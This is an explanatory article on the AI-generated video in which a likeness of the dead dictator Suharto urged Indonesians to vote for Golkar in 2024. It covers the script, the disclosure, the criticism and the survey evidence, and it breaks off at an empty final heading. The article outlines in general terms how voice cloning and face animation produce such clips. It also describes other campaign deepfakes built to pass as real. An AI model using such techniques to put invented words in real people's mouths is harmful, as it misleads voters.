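# Golkar's AI-generated Suharto video in Indonesia's 2024 election

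## What was the Suharto video, and who was behind it?

The Suharto video is an AI-generated clip, about three minutes long, in which a likeness of the former Indonesian president Suharto asks Indonesians to vote for the Golkar party. Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of Golkar, posted it on his social media accounts in early January 2024, almost sixteen years after Suharto's death and about five weeks before a general election.

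Suharto (Indonesian sources usually write Soeharto) was an army general who took power in the mid-1960s and ruled for 32 years through a military-backed regime called the New Order. He resigned in May 1998, in the upheaval that followed the Asian financial crisis, and died in January 2008. Indonesians are still divided over his record of economic growth, mass killing and corruption.

Golkar, short for Golongan Karya or "functional groups", was Suharto's electoral vehicle and won all six elections the New Order held between 1971 and 1997. Accounts of the video disagree about whether he founded the party. BenarNews, in *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*, says he did. Priyono, in *Countenancing Disinformation*, says he joined after it was established, which is closer to the usual history, since Golkar dates from 1964, before he held power. The party outlived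 his regime and remains one of the country's largest.

On 14 February 2024, Indonesians elected a president, a vice-president, and the members of the national and regional legislatures. The General Elections Commission (KPU) runs these elections and writes the campaign rules. The Election Supervisory Agency (Bawaslu) monitors the campaign and handles reported violations. Golkar had no presidential candidate of its own. It backed Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and Suharto's former son-in-law, as CNN's Heather Chen reported in the February 2024 article *AI ‘resurrects’ long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering*. Much of the later English-language coverage relies on this article.

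Some of that coverage conflates the presidential and legislative elections. Futurism (2024) called the clip a de facto endorsement of Prabowo, and Fortune (2025) described Suharto as "endorsing its candidate". In the script, Suharto asks for votes for Golkar's legislators and does not name Prabowo, so any benefit to Prabowo was indirect.

The clip is a deepfake, meaning video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. It also uses voice cloning, which generates new speech in a person's voice from recordings of it.

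### The script

*Etika Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Iklan Politik* (Subadi 2024), a case study from the Jakarta Institute of Arts, includes a full Indonesian transcript of the video, which is the best evidence of its content. The Suharto figure opens with the Islamic invocation "in the name of God" and reminds viewers that on 14 February they will decide the nation's fate by choosing representatives who can hear the people's wishes and act on them. He then introduces himself as President Soeharto, the second president of Indonesia, and invites viewers to choose representatives from Golkar, who he says can carry on his dream of the country's progress.

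Midway through the speech, the figure says he has dreamed of an advanced and prosperous Indonesia since taking office, and that he pursued this dream by building infrastructure such as toll roads and dams with the country's engineers. He credits Presidents Joko Widodo ("Jokowi") and Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono with continuing this work, which he takes as proof that the dream passes from generation to generation. He points to the thousands of "SD Inpres", primary schools that Suharto's government built by presidential instruction, then says he dreams of modern schools for AI and cyber security, where Indonesian children can learn to lead the world in technology.

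The last topic is food. He wants nobody to go hungry and wants staples to have stable prices that everyone can afford. He says Bulog, the state food-logistics agency, should be on the front line, including against the "mafia" who hoard rice. He then says that his dream is the people's dream and that they can realise it together with Golkar. The speech ends with a second request to vote for Golkar on 14 February.

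Several of these lines could not have come from Suharto, who died in January 2008. The clearest example is the election date. Jokowi was still the mayor of a Javanese city when Suharto died and did not become president until 2014. Schools of AI are a political topic of the 2020s. Subadi also includes the praise of Yudhoyono, because he too governed after Suharto. But Yudhoyono took office in 2004 and Suharto lived through the first three years of his presidency, so Suharto could have said that line, although it was invented.

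The script skips the three presidents who held office between Suharto and Yudhoyono, and it does not mention how the New Order ended. Roads, schools and rice prices were the parts of Suharto's record that his admirers already praised, and the script links each of them to something a voter in 2024 might want from a legislator. It does not name Erwin Aksa or any other candidate.

### The likeness

The figure sits at a table in a batik shirt and a peci, the black cap that Indonesian men wear on formal occasions. *Deepfake dalam Pilpres Indonesia Tahun 2024* (Pratama and Setianto, 2024), a Gadjah Mada University thesis on how the campaign's deepfakes framed their subjects, describes this as Suharto's signature dress. It interprets the clothing as an appeal to nostalgia for the stability of his years in power.

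Subadi, who compared a frame from the clip with a photograph of Suharto, judged the voice the most successful part of the imitation. It kept Suharto's Javanese-accented Indonesian, including the "-en" sound he gave to the ends of words. The movement was acceptable overall, though the hands, torso and head were somewhat stiff. The face was weaker because its shape was slightly wrong and the gaze was too sharp. Chen similarly saw a stern-looking man, whereas Indonesians remembered Suharto as the "Smiling General", and found the clip only mildly convincing. Priyono was more impressed and thought the figure spoke like a living person.

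These verdicts differ less than they seem. A viewer could find the voice uncanny and still know that Suharto was dead, which is presumably why The Conversation (2024) counted the clip among the campaign's deepfakes that were fairly easy to debunk.

### From a script to a talking figure

Nobody has identified the software behind the video. Subadi names two commercial services, D-ID and DeepBrain, but only as examples of tools that could produce such a clip, and his account of the technique is a general one. With tools of this kind the work goes roughly as follows:

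1. Someone writes the speech as ordinary text.
2. A voice-cloning program turns the text into audio. It has already learned from many speakers how written words correspond to sounds. From recordings of the target it takes what is particular to that person, such as pitch, pace and accent. Suharto left three decades of broadcast speeches, so material was not scarce.
3. A second program takes a portrait and locates the mouth, jaw, eyes and outline of the head. Having learned from footage of people talking which facial movements go with which sounds, it works out how this face should look at each fraction of a second of the audio.
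4. The program draws each of those positions as a frame of video and joins the frames to the sound.

Subadi also mentions generative adversarial networks, an older and widely used method for making such images. One neural network produces fake images while a second classifies images as real or fake, and training continues until the second is often wrong. It is unknown whether this clip involved one.

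A producer can also film an actor in costume and replace the face, which gives more natural gestures but takes more work. The simplest portrait tools move only the head, so the hand movements that Subadi noticed may mean that the video was made with face replacement or a fuller avatar service. Priyono, drawing on a 2022 primer from the RAND Corporation, writes that a deepfake can take a month to prepare and needs thousands of training images. That is true of a careful face replacement, but a portrait service can work from one photograph, so the video alone is not evidence of a large or expensive operation.

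### When it appeared and how far it travelled

Sources disagree on whether the video was posted on 6 or 7 January 2024. Subadi writes that Erwin Aksa posted it on TikTok, Facebook, X and Instagram at the same time on 7 January. Futurism's text gives 6 January, but the X post embedded in its article is dated 7 January. BenarNews gives both dates, with "Sunday", which was the 7th, in one paragraph and "Jan. 6" in another. Time zones probably explain the difference, because Jakarta is twelve hours ahead of New York in January and a post made there on Sunday morning shows a Saturday date to a reader on the American east coast.

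Priyono gives the third date, 8 January, which is when a separate copy was uploaded to Erwin Aksa's YouTube channel. That copy is 2 minutes 52 seconds long, and its title translates as "Soeharto's Message in Facing the 2024 Election". 7 January is therefore the best date for the first posting.

Two catalogues of AI incidents give later dates, but neither is the date the video was posted. The OECD's incident monitor lists *AI-Generated Deepfake of Soeharto Used in Golkar Campaign* under 9 January. The AI Incident Database dates *Incident 669* to 11 February, more than a month after the event, and lists only one report, Chen's article.

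The video drew most of its views within days of its posting. BenarNews reported at least 4.5 million views on 12 January, five days after it was posted. A month later, Chen put the count on X at more than 4.7 million, as did DailyAI's *Indonesian dictator resurrected by AI for election propaganda* (2024), published on 12 February. If both figures refer to X, as seems likely, the clip gained only about 200,000 views there in the last month of the campaign, even as foreign media discovered it. The counts also don't measure how many Indonesians watched the clip, because one user can account for several views and some viewers were abroad.

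Few figures are available for the other platforms. When Subadi checked Instagram on 12 January, the post had 19,378 likes and 2,346 comments. He collected 100 comments each from Instagram, Facebook and X, but only five from TikTok, which suggests that the TikTok copy drew little discussion.

### Who made it, and did it carry a label?

Press and academic accounts commonly say that Golkar made the video, but the evidence is weaker than the repetition suggests. BenarNews wrote that the party created it, citing "an Indonesian news report" without naming the outlet, and that report remains unidentified. Chen called the clip "Golkar-produced" but gave no source for that. The AI Incident Database lists Golkar as the alleged developer based only on Chen's article, so its entry is not independent confirmation.

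None of these accounts names a studio, a technician or an official who commissioned the work, or quotes the party on the question. Erwin Aksa, a senior Golkar figure, published the video under his own name, and its message was to vote for Golkar. It cannot be established whether the party's central office ordered the video or Aksa did so on his own initiative.

He disclosed that the video was made with AI, at least on X. DailyAI, a small technology news site, translated his whole caption, and its second paragraph begins, "This video was made using AI technology". He then wrote that its purpose was to remind people how much their votes matter. Chen quotes him in nearly the same words but without the part about AI, so readers who know the case only through CNN would not learn that he had disclosed it.

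However, the disclosure came at the end of a long post, and the version Futurism embedded cuts off before it, so a reader had to open the full post to find it. A caption is also lost when somebody downloads a clip and shares it elsewhere. The spoken script does not disclose the use of AI and mentions AI only as a subject that children will study. The YouTube title does not disclose it either. The surviving accounts do not establish whether the video had a written label on screen, or whether the captions on Instagram, Facebook, TikTok and YouTube repeated the notice.

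### Erwin Aksa's own candidacy

Erwin Aksa was a candidate in the 2024 election, though much of the English-language reporting identifies him only by his party post. Transparency International Indonesia's *Why do we need to know the flow of campaign funds?*, a site that profiles candidates and their finances, lists him as Golkar's deputy general chair for strategic development and the main commissioner of Bosowa Group, a company based in Makassar. He was second on Golkar's list for the House of Representatives in DKI Jakarta III, a constituency covering North Jakarta, West Jakarta and the Thousand Islands. Subadi therefore treats the video as an advertisement from a legislative candidate's campaign.

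Under Indonesia's electoral system, Erwin Aksa stood to gain directly if viewers did what the figure asked. The KPU's *Keputusan Komisi Pemilihan Umum Nomor 1206 Tahun 2024* (2024) sets out that each party first wins seats in a constituency, and those seats then go to its candidates with the most personal votes. A viewer in West Jakarta who took the advice and voted Golkar was therefore helping the party win the seat he wanted, even though the script never mentions him.

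Erwin Aksa won a seat in the House. Kompas, in *The dominance of incumbent legislative candidates in DKI Jakarta is difficult to stop* (2024), reported 186,897 votes for him, second to Grace Natalie of the Indonesian Solidarity Party (PSI), who had 193,478. Neither had sat in the House before. PSI fell short of the 4 per cent of the national vote that a party needs to enter the House, so Erwin Aksa had the most votes of the eight members the KPU declared elected in the constituency in August 2024.

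His campaign accounts do not show who paid for the video. Transparency International Indonesia published totals of about 2.54 billion rupiah in receipts (roughly 160,000 US dollars at the time) and about 2.42 billion in spending, without a breakdown that would show a payment for the video.

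## Why did people object, and how was it defended?

Critics complained that the Suharto video deceived voters, used a dead man's face and voice without his permission, and whitewashed a dictatorship. These complaints need to be judged separately, because clear labelling would not necessarily make the video respectful to the dead, and it could mislead people about history even if the family approved of it. Erwin Aksa defended the video by saying that Suharto had developed the country and deserved to be remembered for it.

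### What viewers wrote

Only Subadi counted public reactions, using a sample of comments from Erwin Aksa's four accounts. He coded a comment as negative if it was angry, fearful or opposed, and as positive if it agreed with the video or praised it.

| Platform | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 42 | 37 | 21 | 100 |
| Facebook | 27 | 56 | 17 | 100 |
| X | 65 | 34 | 1 | 100 |
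| TikTok | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| All | 134 | 131 | 40 | 305 |

These figures can't support Subadi's conclusion that social media users disagreed with the video. Negative comments made up 44 per cent of the sample and outnumbered neutral ones by only three comments, so recoding two of them as neutral would put neutral comments ahead. The lead also depends on comments from X. On the other platforms combined, about a third of comments (69 of 205) were negative, and neutral comments were the largest group.

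The coding is also loose. One commenter thanked Suharto and predicted that his son-in-law Prabowo would carry on his ideals, and Subadi uses this comment as an example of both a neutral and a positive comment. He explains that many "neutral" comments supported a presidential candidate. Another of his neutral examples is "Gaskeun", roughly "go for it", which sounds like approval. He does not explain how he chose the comments, and people who comment under a politician's post are not a cross-section of voters.

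Commenters who disliked the video felt sorry for Suharto, thought Erwin Aksa had gone too far, or wrote that nobody should dig the dead out of their graves. Those who liked it prayed for Suharto and recalled his achievements, such as Indonesia being able to export rice. In the examples Subadi gives, nobody complains of being fooled or mentions the killings of 1965.

### Did it deceive anyone?

There is little evidence that viewers mistook the figure for the living Suharto, whose death had been national news. BenarNews reported that one X user told Erwin Aksa "This is clearly a lie", which suggests that the user was not fooled. Anton Pratama, a retired officer of 55 whose son showed him the clip, told Chen that he was worried about Suharto and his ideology becoming popular again, not about "believing he is still alive".

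Few younger voters had adult memories of Suharto's rule to check the speech against, though most would have known that he was dead. Indonesians can vote at 17, so the youngest voters in 2024 were babies when he died, and a 40-year-old had been about 14 when he resigned.

The video could also mislead viewers who know that the speaker is artificial, because they may still believe that the real Suharto would have wanted them to vote for Golkar. Subadi warns that the video could make the support seem authentic, and asks who is responsible for words that an AI figure speaks. Nobody can know what Suharto would have thought of his old party in 2024, or of Jokowi, whom the figure praises. Not all of Suharto's own children had stayed with Golkar. His son Tommy founded a rival party, Berkarya, in 2016, and his daughter Titiek left Golkar in 2018 and stood in the 2024 election for Gerindra, Prabowo's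 party.

This version of the charge is stronger, but it also lacks evidence that the video affected viewers, since nobody asked them what they had inferred about Suharto's wishes. Gugum Ridho Putra, who coordinates an election advocacy group, told BenarNews that AI "could be used in a deviant way" to mislead voters. He was warning about the technology in general and did not point to anyone this clip had misled.

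Later fakes of Suharto suggest that the risk of deception is not zero. A fact-check by the state news agency ANTARA, *Hoaks video Soeharto komentari kasus dugaan penggunaan ijazah palsu*, examines a four-minute Facebook video in which he comments on the allegation that Jokowi's university diploma was forged. That dispute flared up long after Suharto's death. Fact-checkers examine many claims that few people believe, so the check does not prove that the video deceived anyone.

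### A dead man's consent

Suharto had died and could not agree to the video, so his family's consent would have been the nearest substitute. BenarNews, Chen and Subadi do not report that his children gave permission or commented. The family may have agreed or objected in private, or not cared.

Indonesian law gives heirs some control over portraits, but it fits this case badly. Article 12 of the Copyright Law of 2014 forbids the use of a portrait in commercial advertising without written consent from the person shown or that person's heirs. The law defines a portrait as a photographic work with a human subject. Suharto's family would therefore have had to argue that an AI-generated figure counts as a photographic work, perhaps because its makers started from a photograph, and that an appeal for votes counts as commercial advertising. The second argument looks harder to win. The Criminal Code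 in force in 2024 also allowed close relatives to file a complaint over defamation of the dead, but the video flattered Suharto and would be hard to call defamatory. The family is not known to have brought a case under either law.

The commenters' objection was moral, and consent from Suharto's heirs would not have fully answered it, because someone who thinks it wrong to make the dead campaign will probably think so even if the family agrees. But consent does affect how people classify political deepfakes. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of AI in political communication in India and Taiwan, distinguishes "auth fakes", serious portrayals authorised by the candidates shown, from "soft fakes", which are humorous or flattering. Several Indian candidates authorised AI versions of themselves. The Suharto video was serious and flattering, but Suharto was dead and could not have authorised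 it.

Other campaigns also used AI to recreate dead politicians at about the same time, but their claims to permission differed. M. Karunanidhi, who led the DMK party in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, died in 2018. In January 2024 an AI version of him appeared on a screen at a book launch, where it congratulated an old colleague and praised the leadership of his own son, M. K. Stalin. By then Stalin led both the party and the state government. The family was therefore unlikely to object, but Stalin, the relative best placed to give consent, also gained from the speech.

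In February 2024 the Lincoln Project, a group founded by Republican opponents of Donald Trump, released an advertisement in which an AI version of Trump's father Fred, who died in 1999, berates his son. The AI Incident Database lists this as a similar incident to the Suharto video, but the advertisement used a dead father's authority to attack a candidate rather than to ask for votes for a party. Because it attacked his own son, nobody would have assumed that the family approved, and a viewer could easily recognise it as mockery.

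The practice has continued. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation law, cites a video of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, that circulated before the country's 2025 election, ten years after his death.

### The record the script leaves out

The achievements in the script have a basis in fact. Suharto's government built more than 60,000 primary schools in the 1970s, and economists have credited the programme with raising schooling and wages. According to official figures, poverty fell from about 60 per cent of the population in 1970 to about 11 per cent in 1996. Indonesia was also self-sufficient in rice for a time in the 1980s.

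The script contains nothing about how Suharto came to power. After a failed coup in 1965, which the army blamed on the Indonesian Communist Party, soldiers and civilian militias killed party members and suspected sympathisers. No reliable count of the deaths exists. BenarNews gives historians' estimates of 200,000 to 800,000, while Arab News' *Despite controversy, Indonesia honors military ruler Suharto as national hero* gives 500,000 to 1 million. Many scholars now use a working figure of at least half a million. The regime also detained hundreds of thousands of people, most without trial, and sent more than 10,000 to a prison colony on the island of Buru.

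In the video's speech, Suharto dreams that no one will go hungry, which is grim given the history of East Timor. His army invaded in December 1975, and Indonesia occupied the territory until 1999. East Timor's truth commission later estimated at least 102,800 conflict-related deaths between 1974 and 1999, most of them from hunger and illness.

Repression continued inside Indonesia. *Indonesia President Prabowo honours late strongman Soeharto, raising fears of authoritarian resurgence* (Suhenda and Indra, 2025) describes the summary executions of 1982 to 1985 known as the "mysterious shootings", a 1989 massacre at Talangsari in Lampung, and torture at a site in Aceh from 1989 to 1998. At least 23 activists were kidnapped or disappeared in 1997 and 1998. The army dismissed Prabowo in 1998 for kidnapping student activists, according to Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia’s President Declares Late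 Dictator Soeharto a ‘National Hero’* (2025).

The script also leaves out corruption, although the AI-generated Suharto talks about fighting a rice "mafia". *Time* magazine reported in 1999 that Suharto and his children controlled assets worth 15 billion US dollars, a finding cited in the Asia Research Institute's *Why can(‘t) Indonesia’s longest serving president, Suharto, be granted National Hero honour?* (2025). Prosecutors tried to bring him to court for graft, but the case collapsed because of his health.

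The most telling omission is Suharto's fall in 1998. The AI-generated Suharto calls for stable food prices, but food prices more than doubled that year. The speech does not mention that Indonesians forced him out, or that the later presidents it praises won office through the free elections that followed.

The complaint of whitewashing is the best supported of the three, because anyone can check it by comparing the video's transcript with the historical record, without guessing what viewers believed or what the family wanted. It would apply equally to a Golkar leaflet with the same text, however, and campaign advertisements do not usually mention the crimes of a party's founder.

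Priyono goes further and argues that such videos can alter collective memory, the version of the past that a society shares. Priyono reasons that people continually rebuild their memories from the material around them, and that a moving face with a familiar voice is more persuasive than text. Young people increasingly learn history from short videos, so a deepfake that mixes fact with invention could become part of what they believe about the past, especially if they have no memories of their own to correct it.

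The mechanism is plausible, but Priyono has no before-and-after measure of what viewers believed about Suharto. The paper relies on comments and describes them inconsistently, first reporting that citizens prayed for Suharto and called him the best leader, then that most comments were protests. Even the admiring comments may have come from people who already admired him. Soe Tjen Marching, an Indonesian academic at SOAS in London, told Chen that the clip went viral because Suharto "still has many supporters".

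### The defence, and what AI adds

Erwin Aksa did not answer the complaint about consent or the omissions in the script. He wrote on X that he was "very proud of Suharto because he successfully developed Indonesia", that people should respect this and remember his services, and that "Golkar was there". He also called the video a reminder that votes matter, but it twice asked viewers to vote for Golkar.

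The appeal to Suharto's record deserves more weight. Many Indonesians credit him with growth and stability, and his admirers call him the "father of development". A party that served him for three decades is entitled to tell voters it is proud of that record. Pratama and Setianto conclude that the video strengthened Golkar's image as a party of stability and progress, which is an ordinary aim for a campaign.

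Using dead leaders in campaigns isn't new either. PDI-P, the party led by the daughter of Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, has long campaigned with his portrait. Memes of Suharto also circulated before AI. In a popular one, he smiles beside a Javanese caption that means "How are you? Wasn't it better in my time?" The Asia Research Institute essay describes these memes as nostalgia disguised as humour, which makes repression easier to laugh off.

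People were putting words in Suharto's mouth before AI, since the meme's caption is as invented as the video's speech. But the meme is a one-line joke, and a portrait leaves viewers to decide what he would have thought. The video had Suharto give specific opinions about a world he never saw, speaking for three minutes in the first person and in his own accent. Golkar could have said for itself that it would continue his work, but the video made that claim a testimonial from Suharto. He could not correct or withdraw it, and no journalist could ask him about 1965.

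### From campaign figure to National Hero

The dispute over Suharto's reputation grew after the election. In 2024 lawmakers removed his name from a 1998 decree of the People's Consultative Assembly that called for an investigation into his alleged corruption. In April 2025, with Prabowo now president, supporters again proposed Suharto for the title of National Hero, Indonesia's highest state honour, as they had in 2008 and 2010.

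On 10 November 2025 Prabowo gave the title to Suharto and nine others. Suharto's daughter Tutut and son Bambang accepted it for him, which shows that they welcomed the honour but isn't evidence of what they thought of the video. According to Suhenda and Indra, an announcer at the ceremony praised Suharto for leading the disarmament of Japanese troops in Yogyakarta in 1945. The historian Ody Dwicahyo remarked that the government had to go that far back to find something uncontroversial. The video, by contrast, had praised Suharto for what he did as president.

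More than 80 public figures, including historians, signed a letter of protest. Human Rights Watch argued that the failure to hold Suharto and his generals to account had made it easier to distort history, and that the award would make justice for victims even harder to achieve. Amnesty International Indonesia and an alliance of historians demanded that the government revoke the title. Critics also noted that the same honours list included Marsinah, a labour activist who was abducted and murdered during Suharto's rule.

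Idrus Marham, a Golkar deputy chairman, replied for the party in a statement reported in VOI's *Hero Title Debate* (2025). He asked the public to respect the president's decision and warned that hatred could damage national unity. He said every leader has strengths and weaknesses, and Indonesians should continue Suharto's strengths and leave his shortcomings behind. This defence was more candid than the video's because it conceded that Suharto had shortcomings, though Idrus did not name them. Mahfud MD, who had run for vice-president against Prabowo's ticket in 2024, accepted that criticism of Suharto was legitimate but thought Suharto met the legal requirements for the hero title.

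There is no evidence that the video helped bring about the award. The campaign for the title began more than a decade before the video, and Prabowo had family and political reasons to support it. The video and the campaign both drew on an admiration for Suharto that has not faded. *Mendikdasmen Sebut Jasa Soeharto Jadi Fondasi Penting bagi Pendidikan Indonesia* (Murti, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the education minister, Abdul Mu'ti, credited Suharto with laying important foundations for Indonesian schooling. The minister was speaking at an attempt in Jakarta to set a record for sketching Suharto's face.

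## How did it fit into the campaign, and did it win votes?

All three presidential campaigns used AI in the 2024 election, and fake clips of politicians had been spreading since at least October 2023. Observers told Chen that official party campaigns featured dozens of deepfakes. The Suharto video had something in common both with the AI material that openly polished a candidate's image and with the material that tried to pass off invented speech as real.

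### The campaign's other AI material

The most visible use of AI was a cartoon of Prabowo, a former special forces commander accused of human rights abuses who had lost two presidential elections. His 2024 campaign presented him as "gemoy", slang for cute or cuddly. The American think tank CFR traced the cartoon to Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Reuters' *Generative AI faces major test as Indonesia holds largest election since boom* (2024) described the cartoon on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers, and in TikTok posts tagged #Prabowo. It reported about 19 billion views for all posts with that tag, whether or not they showed the cartoon. A 19-year-old shopkeeper in East Jakarta told Reuters that she planned to vote for Prabowo and liked him because he was cuddly.

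Prabowo's digital team also ran a website and app that let supporters generate pictures of themselves posing with the candidates after they provided personal information. Nuurrianti Jalli and Maria Monica Wihardja warned in Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that such data could be used for "micro-targeting", which means tailoring political messages to small groups or individual voters.

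Inside Indonesia's *The great rebrand* cites surveys from a month before the vote as a sign that the gemoy campaign on TikTok mattered to Prabowo's popularity. But that campaign also relied on dance clips and music, so the surveys do not show how much the AI images contributed.

Gerindra, Prabowo's party, used AI-generated children in a television advertisement because campaign rules bar real children from appearing. A party spokesman, Budisatrio Djiwandono, said it was understandable that some viewers thought the children were real. The objection was that AI let the party get around a rule meant to keep children out of politics. The advertisement did not attribute false words to any real person, since the children were not copies of anyone.

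The campaigns of Anies Baswedan and Ganjar Pranowo, the other two presidential candidates, offered voters chatbots. Anies's chatbot answered questions on WhatsApp about his policies and ran on a model from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Voters presumably knew that software was replying, and the main risk was a wrong answer. Nine senior campaign staffers said that OpenAI's models powered many of the election's AI tools, according to Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election*. The report also described campaigns and their vendors testing the limits of OpenAI's and Midjourney's guidelines.

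Other clips depended on people mistaking them for real recordings. In one audio clip that spread in January 2024, Surya Paloh, the chairman of the NasDem party, seemed to scold Anies, whom he backed. It made Anies look like Paloh's puppet.

Two fake videos from November 2023 flattered Prabowo and Anies by showing them speaking fluent Arabic, a language neither man speaks, according to a report carried by APSN (2024). In Muslim-majority Indonesia, fluent Arabic suggests religious learning. Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024), in *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*, trace the Prabowo clip to a speech he had given in Indonesian at the defence ministry. Another fake showed President Jokowi speaking Mandarin in a speech he had originally given in English.

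The closest parallel to the Suharto video was a TikTok clip in which Sandiaga Uno, then a government minister, seemed to endorse a candidate for the legislature. Silalahi, Natassya and Evelina (2024) discuss the two clips together in *Penggunaan Deepfake Terkait Penyebaran Isu Hoaks Pada Masa Kampanye Pemilu 2024* and class both as hoaxes. Both clips invented a famous man's endorsement for a legislative race, but Sandiaga, unlike Suharto, was alive and could deny his.

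### Where the Suharto video belongs

"Hoax" is not quite the right word for the Suharto video. Erwin Aksa posted it under his own name, and his caption on X disclosed the use of AI. In that respect it resembled the Prabowo cartoon, and the two had similar defences. Thai PBS World's *Indonesia CSOs fight deep fake elections* reports that the teams behind them called them harmless and argued that neither attacked another candidate. (The article wrongly has Suharto asking for votes for Prabowo.)

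Prabowo's campaign controlled his cartoon, and he could answer for whatever it did. The Suharto video differed because it gave Suharto opinions about the 2024 election, and he had no say in them. In this respect, it was closer to the Paloh audio.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) sorts campaign uses of AI into operations, outreach and deception. It lists deepfake impersonation of political figures under deception, which it defines by an intent to influence people through misrepresentation. The Suharto video was a deepfake impersonation, but the evidence of such an intent is weak. Jalli and Wihardja thought its makers probably meant to convey a message rather than deceive. The video is most accurately described as an openly published impersonation.

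### How far could it have reached?

Golda Benjamin of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, told Chen that deepfakes "can greatly influence an election" because they can reach millions of people in seconds and sway them. Wasisto Raharjo Djati, a political researcher at Indonesia's National Research and Innovation Agency, told BenarNews in January 2024 that the use of AI in the campaign was "still reasonable", although he thought future elections would need special rules on content.

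These two views conflict less than they seem to. Benjamin was describing what deepfakes can do in general, and offered no evidence that one had changed votes in Indonesia. Wasisto was judging how the campaigns had behaved so far, and the Paloh audio became news later that month. BenarNews also reports that an analyst, apparently Wasisto, said the campaigns had been free of AI misinformation until the Suharto video. That was too generous, since the communications ministry had labelled the Arabic Prabowo clip a hoax on 9 November 2023.

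Silalahi and colleagues give the number of registered voters as 204,807,222. The video's 4.7 million views on X equal about 2.3 per cent of that number. The share of registered voters who watched it there must have been smaller, because the count includes repeat and foreign views.

Most of the X views came more than a month before polling day, which left plenty of time for any effect to fade.

But the video's total reach could have been higher than 2.3 per cent, because that figure leaves out TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, as well as copies that people forwarded privately or saw in news reports.

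### What the voter survey found

The best evidence on how Indonesians received the campaign's deepfakes comes from a panel survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia (LSI). Interviewers questioned a nationally representative sample of 2,020 voters face to face in 34 provinces, and 1,919 of them took part in both waves. The first wave ran from 17 to 27 November 2023, just before the official campaign, and the second from 2 to 9 February 2024, just before the vote.

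In the second wave, interviewers played the Paloh clip and the Arabic Prabowo clip. After each one they asked whether the respondent had come across it before and whether the event had really happened. Muhtadi and Wihardja report these answers:

| Clip | Had seen or heard it before | Thought it really happened | Doubted it | Did not know or answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paloh scolding Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% | 68.4% | 14.0% |
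| Prabowo speaking Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% | 60.4% | 11.4% |

The interviewers played the Arabic speech to everyone in the sample and then asked everyone about it. Of the sample, 28.2 per cent believed the speech and 18.6 per cent recalled seeing it before, so at least 9.6 per cent believed it without recalling having seen it. The belief figures therefore measure how convincing each clip was when an interviewer played it, not how many people it fooled during the campaign.

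The exposure figures are a useful check on the X calculation. If 18.6 per cent of all registered voters had seen the Arabic clip, its audience would be about 38 million people. People can misremember what they have watched, but the figure suggests that a deepfake could reach far more people nationally than the view count of one post indicates.

Muhtadi and Wihardja tested whether political preference affected belief in the clips. In the first wave of interviews, respondents had rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each presidential ticket. The researchers estimated how the odds of believing a clip changed with each rating, after adjusting for age, gender, income, education and religion. They used the earlier ratings to rule out the possibility that the clips had shaped the preferences, but this works less well for the Arabic clip, which was already circulating before the first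 interviews.

People who leaned towards Anies were less likely to believe that Paloh had scolded him, a result that was statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. Respondents who leaned towards Anies or Ganjar were also less likely to believe that Prabowo had spoken Arabic, but that result was significant only at the 85 per cent level. This means a pattern as strong could appear by chance up to 15 times in 100 if there were no real relationship. The Arabic result was no longer significant when the analysis accounted for whether people got election news from TikTok.

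Prabowo's supporters were neither more nor less likely to believe the Arabic clip. This is somewhat at odds with the report carried by APSN that the Arabic videos had led many supporters to think the candidates were accomplished linguists with strong Islamic credentials.

There was weaker evidence that voters' preferences affected which clips they saw. The only significant result was that voters who leaned towards Ganjar were less likely to have seen the Arabic clip. The patterns were stronger when the analysis used ratings from the second wave, and Prabowo's supporters then appeared more likely to believe he had spoken Arabic. But respondents gave those ratings in the same round of interviews as their answers about the clips, so the analysis cannot show whether their preferences came before they saw or believed the clips.

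Respondents who had finished upper secondary school or university were also less likely to believe either clip than those who had not finished primary school.

### Did people believe the Suharto video?

Muhtadi and Wihardja's analysis covers only the Paloh and Arabic clips, but Jalli and Wihardja give a further result from the research in Fulcrum: 14.5 per cent of respondents believed the Suharto speech was authentic. That was not far below the share who believed the Paloh audio, although Suharto had been dead for sixteen years.

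The 14.5 per cent of respondents who called the speech authentic are the strongest evidence that the video could deceive people, although nobody complained of being fooled in the published examples of comments under Aksa's posts. But the article does not give the wording of the question, the number of people who had already seen the video, or a breakdown by party. A respondent who called the speech authentic may have taken it for old footage, without thinking that Suharto was alive. The figure also does not show that 14.5 per cent of the electorate fell for the video during the campaign, because most of these respondents may never have seen it outside the interview.

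Whether viewers believed the video was real is also a poor guide to whether it won votes. A viewer could think the speech was genuine and still dislike Suharto, or know it was artificial, feel nostalgic and vote for Golkar. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare the party choices of similar people who had and had not watched the video, ideally after randomly assigning who would see it. The voting scales that Muhtadi and Wihardja used covered presidential tickets, and Golkar had no candidate of its own in that race.

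Later research on the same election gives some reason to doubt that the video had a large effect. *Disinformation and Election Propaganda* (Wihardja, Muhtadi and Lee, 2025) examined swing voters, who were undecided or only loosely attached to a presidential candidate. These voters changed their votes when they came to believe particular propaganda narratives or stopped believing them, but seeing more disinformation or propaganda was not enough by itself. Voters aged 15 to 24 named TikTok as their most important source of election news, yet even they ranked it tenth of fifteen sources for trust. These findings concern the presidential race, so they apply only indirectly to a video that asked people to vote for Golkar's legislative candidates.

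Broader reviews are similarly cautious. At an August 2024 seminar, Jalli described AI misinformation as an emerging problem but not yet a dominant one in the region, according to ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute's *Hybrid Seminar on “Disinformation and Misinformation in Election Campaigns in Southeast Asia”* (2024). The Strategist's *Southeast Asia Faces AI Influence on Elections* (2025) found that Indonesia's election had exposed both real harms and overhyped concerns. No estimate of how many votes the Suharto video won or lost has surfaced.

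### Golkar's election result

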